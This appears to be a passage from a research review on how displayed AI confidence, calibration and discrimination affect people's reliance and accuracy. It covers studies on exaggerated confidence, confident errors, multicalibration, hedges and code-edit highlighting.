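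Workers who couldn't see the model's confidence chose its answer about equally often at every confidence level. Those who could see it chose the model's answer much more often when the confidence was above 80%. Below 80% the two groups hardly differed, though below 60% the workers who saw the confidence seemed to rely on the model slightly less. The pattern was the same when workers had to decide whether to let the model answer without seeing its prediction. A second experiment, with nine more workers, replaced the confidence with a chart of how each fact had influenced the prediction. The chart didn't affect when they relied on the model.

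The workers' accuracy did not rise when they saw the model's confidence. On their own, they were right in 65% of cases, and they were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, even when it was unsure. Someone who knows only this should always choose the model's answer, so the confidence score can't improve their decisions. When the model was confident, workers mostly agreed with it already, which left few answers to correct. However, each half of the experiment had only 36 people, so it could have missed a gain of a few percentage points.

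### Exaggerating on purpose

The census workers would have done better by following the model more often. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried to get people to do this by exaggerating the AI's confidence. They used the paintings, cities, sarcasm and census tasks, each with 32 questions that had two possible answers. Participants placed a pointer on a scale between the two answers, where the middle meant no idea and the ends meant certainty. The AI's advice then appeared as a mark on the same scale, and they could move their pointer. They earned more for confident answers that were right and less for confident answers that were wrong.

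The researchers first collected several thousand responses from 246 people who were given unaltered advice. They used these responses to train two small neural networks. One predicts whether a person will move the pointer, which happened about half of the time, and the other predicts how far they will move it if they do. People moved it furthest when the AI was confident and disagreed with them.

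The researchers then searched for the change to the confidence scores that would produce the best final answers from these simulated people. If $A$ is the logarithm of the AI's odds for one of the two answers, the software shows

$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{sign}(A)\,(\alpha|A| + \beta)}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the confidence is unchanged. Increasing $\beta$ raises the lowest confidence the AI can show. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, the AI never shows less than 73%, and 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 96%. The AI still recommends the same answer, and its scores keep their order, so the error-detection AUROC doesn't change. The best value of $\beta$ was large, which suggests that people ignore advice below a certain level of confidence.

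Vodrahalli and colleagues use a simple model to explain why this can help. Suppose a person is overconfident and right only 64% of the time when they feel 80% sure. Suppose also that they follow the AI only if its confidence is at least 10 points above their own. When they feel 80% sure, they won't follow an AI that is 85% confident, even if it is right 85% of the time. If the software shows 91% instead, they switch from an answer with a 64% chance of being right to one with an 85% chance. Under the same model, the software should understate the AI's confidence to someone who trusts the AI too readily.

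The researchers tested the change on 50 new participants in the United States for each task and randomly gave them either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration improved accuracy on nearly all tasks. The researchers then repeated the paintings and cities tasks with 50 people each in the United Kingdom, without refitting the formula. With exaggerated confidence, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. The gain in accuracy was statistically significant when they combined the data from both countries (p = 0.009).

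The "AI" in these experiments was the average answer of earlier participants, so it was less confident on questions that people find hard. A real model's mistakes might follow a different pattern.

### The display misstates what the system knows

A more basic objection is that the exaggerated figure is false. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their display can mislead the user, and they state that the method is not currently suitable for practical use. They present it as evidence that developers should take human behaviour into account.

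The false figure does harm when someone uses it for a decision the developer didn't have in mind. The earlier reader loses 4 from an accepted error and 1 from a check, so their threshold for checking is a 25% chance of error. If the software shows 80% for an answer that is really 60% likely to be right, a reader who takes the figure literally accepts the answer and loses an average of 0.6 more than they would by checking. Vodrahalli and colleagues' formula doesn't account for this loss, because they fitted it to people who had to choose between two answers and couldn't look anything up.

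Developers might also get the same benefit honestly, by telling people how often their own answers are right. Exaggeration helped because people trusted their own answers too much compared with the AI's. Participants knew that the AI was right about 80% of the time, but they got no feedback on individual questions, so they couldn't find out their own accuracy. The experiment didn't include a group that received this information, so it can't show whether exaggeration works better than telling people their accuracy.

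### Ten points too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked 126 people to decide whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60% for one third of the participants, 70% for another third and 80% for the rest. Each person judged ten practice photographs, filled in a questionnaire and then judged 30 more photographs, without learning whether any answer was right.

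Most people thought the AI's confidence was about right. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident.

In a second experiment with 126 new participants, Li and colleagues told people at the start which kind of AI they had. Participants also learned whether their answer was right after each practice photograph, and they learned how accurate they and the AI had been at the end of the practice. The table gives the results for the last 30 photographs, which again came without feedback.

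| AI's average confidence | Followed the AI after disagreeing | Switched to a wrong AI answer | Did not switch to a right AI answer | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No notice or feedback** | | | | |
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 |
| **With notice and feedback** | | | | |
| 60% (too low) | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 |
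| 70% (calibrated) | 59% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 |

The researchers call the third column *misuse* and the fourth *disuse*. The figures are consistent with each other only if misuse is measured as a share of the AI's wrong answers and disuse as a share of its right ones. Disuse is high even with the calibrated AI, because people who already agree with a right answer have no reason to switch.

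In the first experiment, people with the overconfident AI switched to about 3.7 of its 9 wrong answers, compared with 2.5 for people with the calibrated AI. People with the underconfident AI switched to 3.5 of its 21 right answers, compared with 5.7 for people with the calibrated AI. Most of the difference in accuracy thus comes from one or two photographs per person.

The overconfident AI led to more switches to wrong answers but no more to right ones. If its confidence had simply been 10 points higher on every photograph, both kinds of switch should have increased. But the researchers fixed only the average confidence score and a range of 15 points on either side. The three AIs may therefore also have differed in discrimination, for example if the overconfident one was especially confident on photographs it got wrong.

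#### What the notice changed

With the notice and the feedback, about three quarters of participants recognised the miscalibration. Participants with the overconfident AI followed fewer of its wrong answers, but they also rejected more of its right ones. Their accuracy was not significantly better than that of participants who received neither the notice nor the feedback (8.0 against 7.2 points, p = 0.62). With the underconfident AI, the notice and feedback had no significant effect on what people did.

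Trust in the overconfident AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, although its predictions were the same. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a coworker, seeing too much confidence as arrogance and too little as a lack of skill.

A simpler explanation may be the wording of the notice, which gave the direction of the error but not its size. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that is right 70% of the time when it shows 90% confidence, a gap of 20 points, but the real gap was 10. Someone who applied the example to their own AI would have read 80% as 60% and trusted it too little. The wording can't fully explain the result, though, because the matching example for the underconfident AI should have made people trust it too much, and they didn't.

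Every participant in the second experiment received both the notice and the feedback, so the results can't separate their effects. The comparison between the two experiments is also weaker than the comparisons within each, because the researchers ran them one after the other and didn't randomly assign people to them. Still, if a developer knows the size of the miscalibration, correcting the numbers should help people more than warning them, because people with calibrated numbers gained about 12 points in both experiments.

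### Why exaggeration helped in one study and hurt in the other

Both teams found that people follow an AI more when it shows more confidence. This helps them when the AI's answer is better than the one they would otherwise choose. The table's last column gives people's accuracy with unaltered or calibrated confidence.

| Study and task | AI alone | People alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
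| Vodrahalli and colleagues, paintings | 90% | 64% | 76% |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues, cities | 87% | 71% | 77% |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues, sarcasm | 78% | 73% | 76% |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues, census | 78% | 70% | 74% |
| Li and colleagues, cities | 70% | 65% | about 77% |

In all four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used, people would have done better by always following the AI. Almost anything that made them follow it more would therefore have helped. They gained most on the painting and city tasks, where the AI was most accurate.

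In Li and colleagues' study, by contrast, participants who saw calibrated confidence reached about 77% accuracy, assuming they started near the 65% average for these photographs. The AI's accuracy was 70%, so they must have been choosing fairly well when to follow it. Following it every time would have lowered their accuracy by 7 points, and higher confidence pushed people toward following it more often.

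The two results are therefore compatible. Exaggeration can help people who underuse an AI that is much better than they are, and hurt people who are about as good as the AI and already use it selectively. A developer would need to know which kind of user they have, and this could differ between an expert and a beginner using the same software.

Neither team included a group that saw the AI's answers without any confidence figures. Their results therefore don't show whether Li and colleagues' overconfident display is worse than none, or whether Vodrahalli and colleagues' exaggerated figures did better than hiding the original ones would have.

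### What happens when people find out

Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that users may adapt to exaggerated confidence over time. Their experiments couldn't show this because participants answered 32 questions without learning which answers were right. On the tasks above, the AI would have been wrong on three to seven of those questions. Since the formula raises even the lowest confidence, the AI would have seemed fairly confident in all of these mistakes to anyone who found out about them.

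*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied how confident mistakes affect people who get feedback. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and confidence. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned the truth. The researchers invented the questions, so participants couldn't look up the answers. One group saw an AI that behaved consistently throughout. For another group, the AI's answers to questions 11 to 15 were *confidently incorrect*, meaning wrong with a confidence between 70% and 100%. For a third group, these five answers were right but had a confidence between 10% and 40%.

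Five confident errors by the AI had a lasting effect on participants. Those who saw the errors bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the group with the consistent AI, and they judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time instead of 89%. After question 15, they earned 4.0 cents per question, while the group with the consistent AI earned 5.2 cents and the group whose AI had been right but unsure earned 4.2 cents. Underconfidence reduced bets less than overconfidence did, but it reduced earnings almost as much.

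The researchers also varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors in a row | Earned from question 19 on (cents) | Average bet after question 40 (cents) | AI judged correctly after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207 | 6.8 | 92% |
| 1 | 188 | 6.4 | 88% |
| 3 | 193 | 5.9 | 82% |
| 5 | 158 | 5.3 | 90% |
| 7 | 147 | 5.5 | 86% |
| 9 | 118 | 5.8 | 84% |

A single confident error had no statistically significant effect on bets. After five such errors, people eventually judged the AI almost as accurately as the group that had seen none, but they still bet less. Low bets cost money in this game, but in many real decisions a person either accepts an answer or checks it, and someone who makes the right choice hesitantly loses nothing. The drop in bets may therefore overstate the harm to people making those decisions.

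Confident errors on one kind of question also made people less trusting on another. When the confident errors were only in mathematics or only in trivia, people bet about 0.9 cents less on later questions of that kind and about 0.5 cents less on questions of the other kind.

#### What "calibrated" meant in this game

The AI's normal behaviour in Dhuliawala and colleagues' study was not calibrated in the usual sense, although they describe it as calibrated. The AI was right 70% of the time, and its confidence ranged from 45% to 85% when it was right and from 20% to 55% when it was wrong. An answer with 60% confidence was therefore always right, and one with 40% was always wrong. These settings imply an ECE of about 0.27, which is poor, and an error-detection AUROC of about 0.96, which is excellent.

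The group with the consistent AI judged 89% of answers correctly, close to the 91% achievable with the best possible cut-off. So people who got feedback could make good use of badly calibrated numbers, as long as the numbers separated right answers from wrong ones. The five confident errors broke this separation, because until then high confidence had always meant a right answer. The experiment therefore tests discrimination at least as much as calibration.

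This also limits what we can learn from it about exaggeration. Vodrahalli and colleagues used the same formula to raise the confidence of right and wrong answers, which kept the answers in the same order of confidence. Users who get feedback might learn to discount such figures without losing trust in the AI. Dhuliawala and colleagues see no contradiction between the two studies, since the designs differed and only theirs followed trust over time.

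Their result fits the second experiment by Li and colleagues, in which people who learned about an AI's miscalibration also rejected more of its right answers when it was overconfident. Together, the studies suggest that exaggerating confidence is most likely to work on users who never find out how often the AI is right, who are also the users it can mislead for longest.

### Matching the numbers to the person's own confidence

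Exaggeration applies the same change to everyone. Multicalibration, described in the previous section, instead adjusts the AI's confidence to each person's own confidence, and the adjusted figures remain true. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) used a card game to test both multicalibration and their earlier proof that poor human alignment can prevent people who follow confidence in the ordinary way from making the best decisions.

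Each round has a pile of 65 red and black cards. The player sees 21 of them, guesses the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile, and states how confident they are that it is red. The software then shows the AI's confidence that the card is red, and the player can revise their guess. Players gain a point for a right guess, lose one for a wrong guess, and earn a bonus of 12 pence per point. Each player plays 24 rounds and sees the drawn card after each one.

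The AI is calibrated by design. For each confidence it can show, there are two piles, one with more red cards than that confidence implies and one with fewer by the same number. For example, it might show 54% for both a pile with 30 red cards and a pile with 40, because their average, 35, is 54% of 65.

The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards the player saw. In the group with poor alignment, the software favoured red cards when the pile had fewer reds than the AI's figure implied, and black cards when it had more. In the example, players would see about 73% red cards from the pile with 30 reds and only about 35% from the pile with 40, so they would feel surer of red when red was less likely. A second group saw an unbiased sample, and a third saw a sample biased in the opposite direction, which made the difference between the two piles look larger than it was. Alignment was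 much better in the second and third groups, where the largest violations were 0.06 and 0.10, compared with 0.20 in the first.

Of the study's 703 participants, 401 played in one of the four main groups. The other 302 only supplied data for the multicalibration used in the fourth group.

#### Better alignment, better guesses

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez compared the groups by how often the final guess was the more common colour in the pile, rather than by winnings, which depend partly on luck and on how many misleading samples each group saw. They separated rounds in which the first guess was the more common colour from rounds in which it wasn't. When the first guess was wrong by this standard, players in the two well-aligned groups switched to the more common colour more often, by at least 15 percentage points. Any advantage was less clear when the first guess was right, and in some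 rounds the AI misled players in the well-aligned groups.

Ranking the groups by calibration would have put the wrong one first. The poorly aligned group had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.036, compared with 0.055 and 0.090 in the other two.

Alignment may not explain the whole effect, for two reasons. First, the researchers changed what people knew, not what the AI showed. Second, players and the AI disagreed less often in the poorly aligned group, so the AI had fewer chances to help. In the example, a player who sees mostly red cards from the pile with 30 reds guesses red, and the AI's 54% also points to red, so it can't correct the player if that guess is wrong. Looking only at rounds with a wrong first guess doesn't remove this difference between the groups.

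The theory also doesn't explain the size of the effect. The researchers calculated how well players could have done with the best monotone policy, and the result was almost the same in every group. The final guesses differed more between groups, so most of the loss in the poorly aligned group came from players doing worse than they could have with that policy.

#### What multicalibration gained

The fourth group is a cleaner test because its players saw the same kind of misleading samples as the poorly aligned group, and only the AI's numbers changed. The software sorted each player's stated confidence into four levels and divided the AI's confidence into five bands within each level. It then replaced the AI's number with the average share of red cards in the 302 other players' rounds with the same combination of level and band.

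The adjustment reduced the largest violation of alignment from 0.20 to 0.12, while the ECE barely changed, from 0.036 to 0.033. Players with the adjustment chose the better colour about 2 percentage points more often than those without it, whether or not their first guess had been right. The evidence for this improvement was strong when the first guess was right, but when it was wrong, the odds in favour of an improvement were only about 5 to 2.

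Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect with finer bands or more data. The data would be harder to get outside a card game. They knew the exact share of red cards in every pile and used it to compute the new figures. A hospital or law firm would know only whether each answer had turned out right or wrong, so it would need many more cases to estimate the same averages.

### The AI's confidence also changes the person's

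Multicalibration relies on a record of how often answers are right at each level of human confidence. That record goes out of date if people's confidence changes while they work with the AI. Li and colleagues found signs of such changes in the 2025 experiment on self-confidence mentioned in the introduction.

Their 270 participants predicted incomes from census data in three stages of 40 cases. They worked alone in the first stage, with an AI in the second, and alone again in the third. The AI was right 80% of the time and had an average confidence of 80.4%. In every stage, participants stated their confidence in their own answer, and in the second they did so before seeing the AI's. The average gap between their confidence and the AI's shrank in the second stage and stayed smaller in the third. This happened whether the AI gave advice, took part as an equal or made the decision itself.

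Participants' accuracy did not change and averaged only 64%. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 participants had confidence above their accuracy but below the AI's confidence, so moving closer to the AI's confidence made their calibration worse. More accurate participants were slightly more confident in the first stage, but this link was no longer detectable in the later stages, which would make it harder to tell from someone's confidence whether to go with their answer or the AI's.

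When the AI acted as an adviser, people's confidence in their final answers was even closer to the AI's. Their average confidence differed from the AI's by 7.9 points before they saw its advice on each case and by 3.0 points afterwards. This is less surprising, because someone who accepts the AI's answer has reason to accept its confidence too.

Li and colleagues showed everyone the same average AI confidence, so they didn't test whether a more confident AI makes people more confident. No group worked alone in all three stages. Confidence fell for some people who started out more confident than the AI and rose for some who started out less confident. The researchers take this as evidence that people were moving towards the AI's level, rather than just gaining confidence from its help. But people with unusually high or low scores on a first measurement tend to score closer to the average on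 the next, which could explain part of the change.

The effect was weaker among participants who learned after each case whether they had been right. Their confidence was not significantly closer to the AI's in the third stage than in the first.

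## Experiments that change how well the signal separates right from wrong answers

Players in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game did well with badly calibrated numbers that separated right answers from wrong ones, which suggested that this separation, called discrimination, matters a great deal to people. Li and Steyvers (2025) tested this directly in *Beyond Accuracy* by giving people AIs with the same accuracy but different discrimination, which they call metacognitive sensitivity.

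### When to switch to the AI

In their model, a person answers a question, sees the AI's answer and confidence, then keeps their own answer or takes the AI's. The person is right with probability $c_h$ and knows this probability. The AI is right with probability $\theta$. On a log-odds scale, the AI's confidence follows one bell curve for right answers and another, centered lower, for wrong answers. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is $d$. The AUROC is then $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. It is 0.50 when $d$ is 0, 0.76 when $d$ is 1, and 0.99 when $d$ is 3.3.

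The higher the AI's confidence, the more likely it is to be right. At some confidence $c^*$, its chance of being right equals the person's own, so the person should keep their answer below $c^*$ and take the AI's above it. To find this point, let $z$ be the distance of the AI's confidence from the peak for right answers, in standard deviations. By Bayes' rule,

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{AI right}\mid z) = \operatorname{logit}\theta + dz + \tfrac{1}{2}d^2$$

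where $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Setting this equal to $\operatorname{logit} c_h$ and solving for $z$ gives the switch point $r$, and the person's accuracy after seeing the advice follows from it:

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{logit} c_h - \operatorname{logit}\theta}{d} - \frac{d}{2}$$

$$\text{joint accuracy} = \underbrace{c_h\bigl[\theta\,\Phi(r) + (1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)\bigr]}_{\text{keeps own answer}} + \underbrace{\theta\,\bigl[1-\Phi(r)\bigr]}_{\text{takes the AI's}}$$

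Here $\Phi(r)$ is the share of the AI's right answers that fall below the switch point, and $\Phi(r+d)$ is the share of its wrong answers that do.

Suppose the person is right 55% of the time and the AI 66% of the time. If the signal has an AUROC of 0.76, then over 100 questions the person accepts on average 54.9 of the AI's 66 right answers and about half of its wrong ones. They answer the other questions themselves and get 15.7 right, for a total of 70.6 right answers. With an AUROC of 0.99, they accept 63.6 of the AI's right answers and only about 2 of its wrong ones. Their own answers add 18.8, for a total of 82.4.

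An AI that is no more accurate than the person can also be a better adviser than a more accurate AI. If it is right 55% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.99, the total is 77.3, compared with 70.6 for the more accurate AI with an AUROC of 0.76. By the same formula, an AI with an AUROC of 0.99 could match that 70.6 even if it were right only 40% of the time.

This works only if the person can get some questions right when the AI is unsure. Li and Steyvers point out that someone who is almost always wrong should follow the AI every time, so only the AI's accuracy matters. The formula also assumes that the person does equally well on the questions the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. If people and AI find the same questions hard, the gain shrinks. For example, with the 66% accurate AI at an AUROC of 0.99, someone who is right on 55% of all questions but only 30% of those the AI gets wrong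 would reach about 75% accuracy instead of 82%.

### Five AIs in a dot-counting game

To test the model, Li and Steyvers showed 110 people three-second animations of moving dots in four colours and asked which colour was the most common. Each animation had 150 dots of one colour and 100 of each of the others. Participants answered, stated their confidence, saw an AI's answer and its confidence from 0 to 100, and could then revise their own answer and confidence. They learned the right answer after each of the 100 trials. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of five AIs.

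The last column gives the model's prediction for someone who is right 55% of the time alone, the average for all participants.

| AI's accuracy | AUROC | People before advice | People after advice | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

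Among the four AIs with the same accuracy, people's final accuracy rose with the signal's AUROC and was 11 points higher with the best signal than with the worst. A higher AUROC also made participants more likely to outperform both the AI and their own unaided accuracy. With the worthless signal, people did about as well as if they had always taken the AI's answer.

People with the less accurate AI did significantly better than those with the three 66%-accurate AIs whose AUROC was 0.89 or lower. They also did slightly better than the model predicts. They had started out a little above average, and the model leaves out that people's own confidence varies from trial to trial, which also helps them decide when to switch.

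The conditions were favourable. The model assumes that people know how often the AI is right at each level of confidence, and participants could learn this from feedback after every trial. Many chatbot users get little such feedback. The mix of dots was also the same on every trial, so there were no especially hard questions on which people and AI would tend to fail together. Because the experiment did not vary calibration separately, it can't show how much calibration would matter to people without feedback.

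Most current signals also fall far short of an AUROC of 0.99. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that published values for language models cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. For the person and the 66% AI in the example, the formula gives a joint accuracy of 69% at an AUROC of 0.70 and 74% at 0.85. In the experiment, people given a signal with an AUROC of 0.76 were only 2 points ahead of those given an uninformative signal. With about 22 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

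Even within the realistic range, better discrimination can make up for some lost accuracy. By the formula, an AI that is right 56% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.85 helps as much as one that is right 66% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.70. But developers may not often have to choose between accuracy and discrimination, because the more accurate model usually has the better signal too. Li and Steyvers computed both figures for 102 variants of open language models and found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and AUROC on a reading-comprehension test. Three Llama variants were exceptions, with low accuracy and a high AUROC.

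### Labels that fit the answer and labels that don't

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found a larger effect, which they attribute to calibration. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After answering, participants saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on 10 of the puzzles. Its advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence was "calibrated" and by 2 points when it was "miscalibrated".

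The researchers counted confidence as calibrated if it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one, as it was for eight puzzles. They counted the reverse as miscalibrated, which applied to seven puzzles, and the remaining five had medium confidence. But calibration can't be determined from a single answer. The researchers instead varied whether right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones. Every right answer had higher confidence than every wrong one among the eight calibrated puzzles, which is an AUROC of 1, and lower confidence among the seven miscalibrated puzzles, which is an AUROC of 0.

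The same contrast appears in their index of automation bias, which measures how readily people give up a right answer for a wrong one from the AI. The index is 0.14 for calibrated confidence and 0.46 for miscalibrated confidence. The values for low and high confidence are also 0.14 and 0.46, because a wrong answer counts as calibrated exactly when its confidence is low.

Every participant saw both kinds of label in one session. The high and low labels fitted the answer on eight puzzles and misled on seven, so overall they were almost useless as a guide. The researchers sorted the puzzles by whether the label had been a good guide. If people pay any attention to labels, they will do better on the puzzles where the labels happen to fit, even if the labels are random. The result shows that people followed the labels, but not how much they would gain from an AI whose labels usually fit, because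 nobody worked with such an AI.

The puzzles may also explain part of the difference. Everyone saw the same label on the same puzzle, in the same order, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. In their pilot study, people solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone, so most of the possible gain came from accepting the AI's right answers. If the AI got more puzzles right in the set of eight than in the set of seven, the set of eight would have shown a larger gain even without labels.

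Participants found the advice almost as useful when the label didn't fit as when it did, with average ratings of 2.09 and 2.21 on a scale from 1 to 4. The level of confidence on the label made more difference. Advice labelled high confidence had an average rating of 2.48, compared with 1.87 for low confidence. If a developer asked users how useful they found the advice, their answers would therefore reflect how confident it had sounded more than how well its confidence predicted errors.

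### Showing confidence from better and worse AIs

Everyone in these two experiments saw a confidence signal, so neither shows whether a poor signal is worse than none. *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) included groups who saw no confidence signal. Its 135 participants sorted 192 distorted photographs into 16 classes, such as bear, clock and truck. For each photograph, they answered, saw an image classifier's advice, answered again and then learned the right class. About half saw only the classifier's first choice. The others saw its confidence in all 16 classes as shades of green, with darker shades for higher confidence.

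The researchers used three versions of the classifier. The table shows how displaying confidence changed people's odds of giving a right final answer and of switching answers.

| Classifier's accuracy | Odds of a right final answer | Odds of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than people | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| About the same as people | no significant change | 41% higher |
| Better than people | 14% higher | 30% lower |

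These effects are small. Someone who would be right 75% of the time without the display would be right about 70% of the time with it if the AI were the worst classifier, and about 77% if it were the best. But the effects go in opposite directions, so a confidence display that helps with one AI may do harm with another.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the worst classifier's confidence misled people because it was also the most poorly calibrated, though they note that their design can't separate calibration from accuracy. Poor discrimination could also have contributed, since Li and Steyvers found that accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.90 across 20 image classifiers tested on similarly distorted photographs. The display may also have had an effect, because it showed several shaded classes while the other groups saw a single suggestion. A weak classifier that spreads its confidence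 over many classes would give people more alternatives to switch to.

### How much of the signal reaches the reader

Chatbot users often see no confidence figure and have to judge from the text how sure the model is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information is lost this way. In the study, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which the participants never saw.

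In the first experiment, people read the explanations the models normally write and overestimated how often the models were right. Their judgments also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did, a difference Steyvers and colleagues call the *discrimination gap*. A developer who computes the AUROC from the internal score would therefore overstate how well readers can detect errors.

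In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations in three lengths, each opening with words that expressed low, medium or high confidence. People trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. When the opening words matched the model's internal confidence, both the discrimination gap and people's overestimation shrank.

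The researchers had chosen questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. These questions produced many doubtful answers for a signal to flag, so matching the wording to the confidence might help less in ordinary use. Participants also only estimated the chance that an answer was right, and did not decide which answers to accept.

### Hedges on right and wrong moves

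In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 210 participants read recorded conversations in which a person tells an AI which puzzle piece to place. The AI chooses among 24 pieces, many of which look alike, and reports back, but the person can't see which piece it has placed. Participants took the person's role and, for each reply, chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction. The AI had chosen the right piece 36% of the time.

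The researchers measured *action discrimination*, the share of right moves a person accepts minus the share of wrong moves they accept. This is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate from the introduction, calculated from the person's interventions instead of the software's warnings. Someone who accepts every move scores 0, and so does someone who accepts none.

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Action discrimination (points) |
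|---|---|---|---|
| Original reply | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Reply with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description, and hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description, and hedges where the AI was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original reply and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

For the third row, the researchers used their knowledge of the right pieces to add an expression of uncertainty to 36 wrong moves, about half of the total, and to no right ones. With these perfectly placed hedges, participants did as well as those who could see the board.

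A real system has to place hedges without the correct answers, so for the fourth row the researchers had the AI estimate how likely each piece was to be the intended one. They added the same hedge wherever the probability was spread over many pieces. This put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. The hedges carried little information about whether a move was wrong, because 69% of hedged moves were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. Participants still heeded them, accepting only 49% of the hedged right moves, while people who saw the same moves without a hedge accepted 87%.

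Poelitz and colleagues conclude that a poorly targeted hedge can do more harm than good. Action discrimination was clearly lower with these hedges than with perfectly placed ones, by 27 points. It is less certain that they are worse than no hedges at all, because action discrimination was 11.5 points lower than with the description alone, which could be chance (p = 0.14). Participants also only said how they would respond to a recorded conversation, and their choices had no consequences.

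The precise description raised action discrimination by about 21 points, although it contained no information about the AI's confidence. Participants knew what the person had asked for, so once they learned which piece the AI had placed, they could find many of the errors themselves. When people can recognise an error on sight, a clear account of what the AI has done may help more than a typical confidence signal.

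The recordings also show that the AI's own uncertainty was a poor guide because it reflected how vague the instruction was much better than whether the move was wrong. When the researchers made the instructions vaguer, the AI made more mistakes and its uncertainty rose, as it should. But when they added pieces that resembled the right one, the error rate rose from 19% to 50% while the AI's uncertainty barely changed. The AI often chose a look-alike with almost the same confidence it would have had in the right piece.

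### What should the signal predict?

A language model writing text or code assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word), and some tools highlight the improbable ones. But an improbable token isn't necessarily a mistake. When a model names a new variable in a program, it has many equally good options, so each has a low probability.

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared such highlights with highlights of tokens that programmers were likely to change. To find those tokens, they first had nine programmers correct code that a model had written for a set of short tasks, with six programmers working on each task. They highlighted every token that at least four of the six had edited. They set the probability threshold for the other highlights so that both kinds covered about the same amount of text, 203 and 205 characters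 in the three tasks chosen for the main study.

In the main study, 30 other programmers corrected the same code for these three tasks. Each programmer did one task without highlights and one with each kind of highlight, in random order, and had up to 10 minutes per task.

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
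| Reached the time limit | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests the code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens changed | – | 26% | 65% |

Programmers were significantly faster with highlights of likely edits than with highlights of improbable tokens. They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The time limit probably made the difference look smaller, because far more people ran out of time in the other two conditions. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Highlights of improbable tokens brought no measurable benefit.

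The programmers also seem to have worked out which highlights were worth following. Without highlighting, they changed 47% of the tokens in the likely-edit group, and highlighting raised this to 65%. For the improbable tokens, the share rose only from 23% to 26%. One participant ignored these highlights completely because they were so frequent.

The likely-edit highlights helped partly because they were based on corrections people had made to exactly the same code. A tool for everyday programming would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet, so it would make more mistakes. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training such a predictor on records of how programmers change a tool's suggestions. Their experiment shows what programmers could gain from very good predictions, but it doesn't show how accurate a trained predictor would be.

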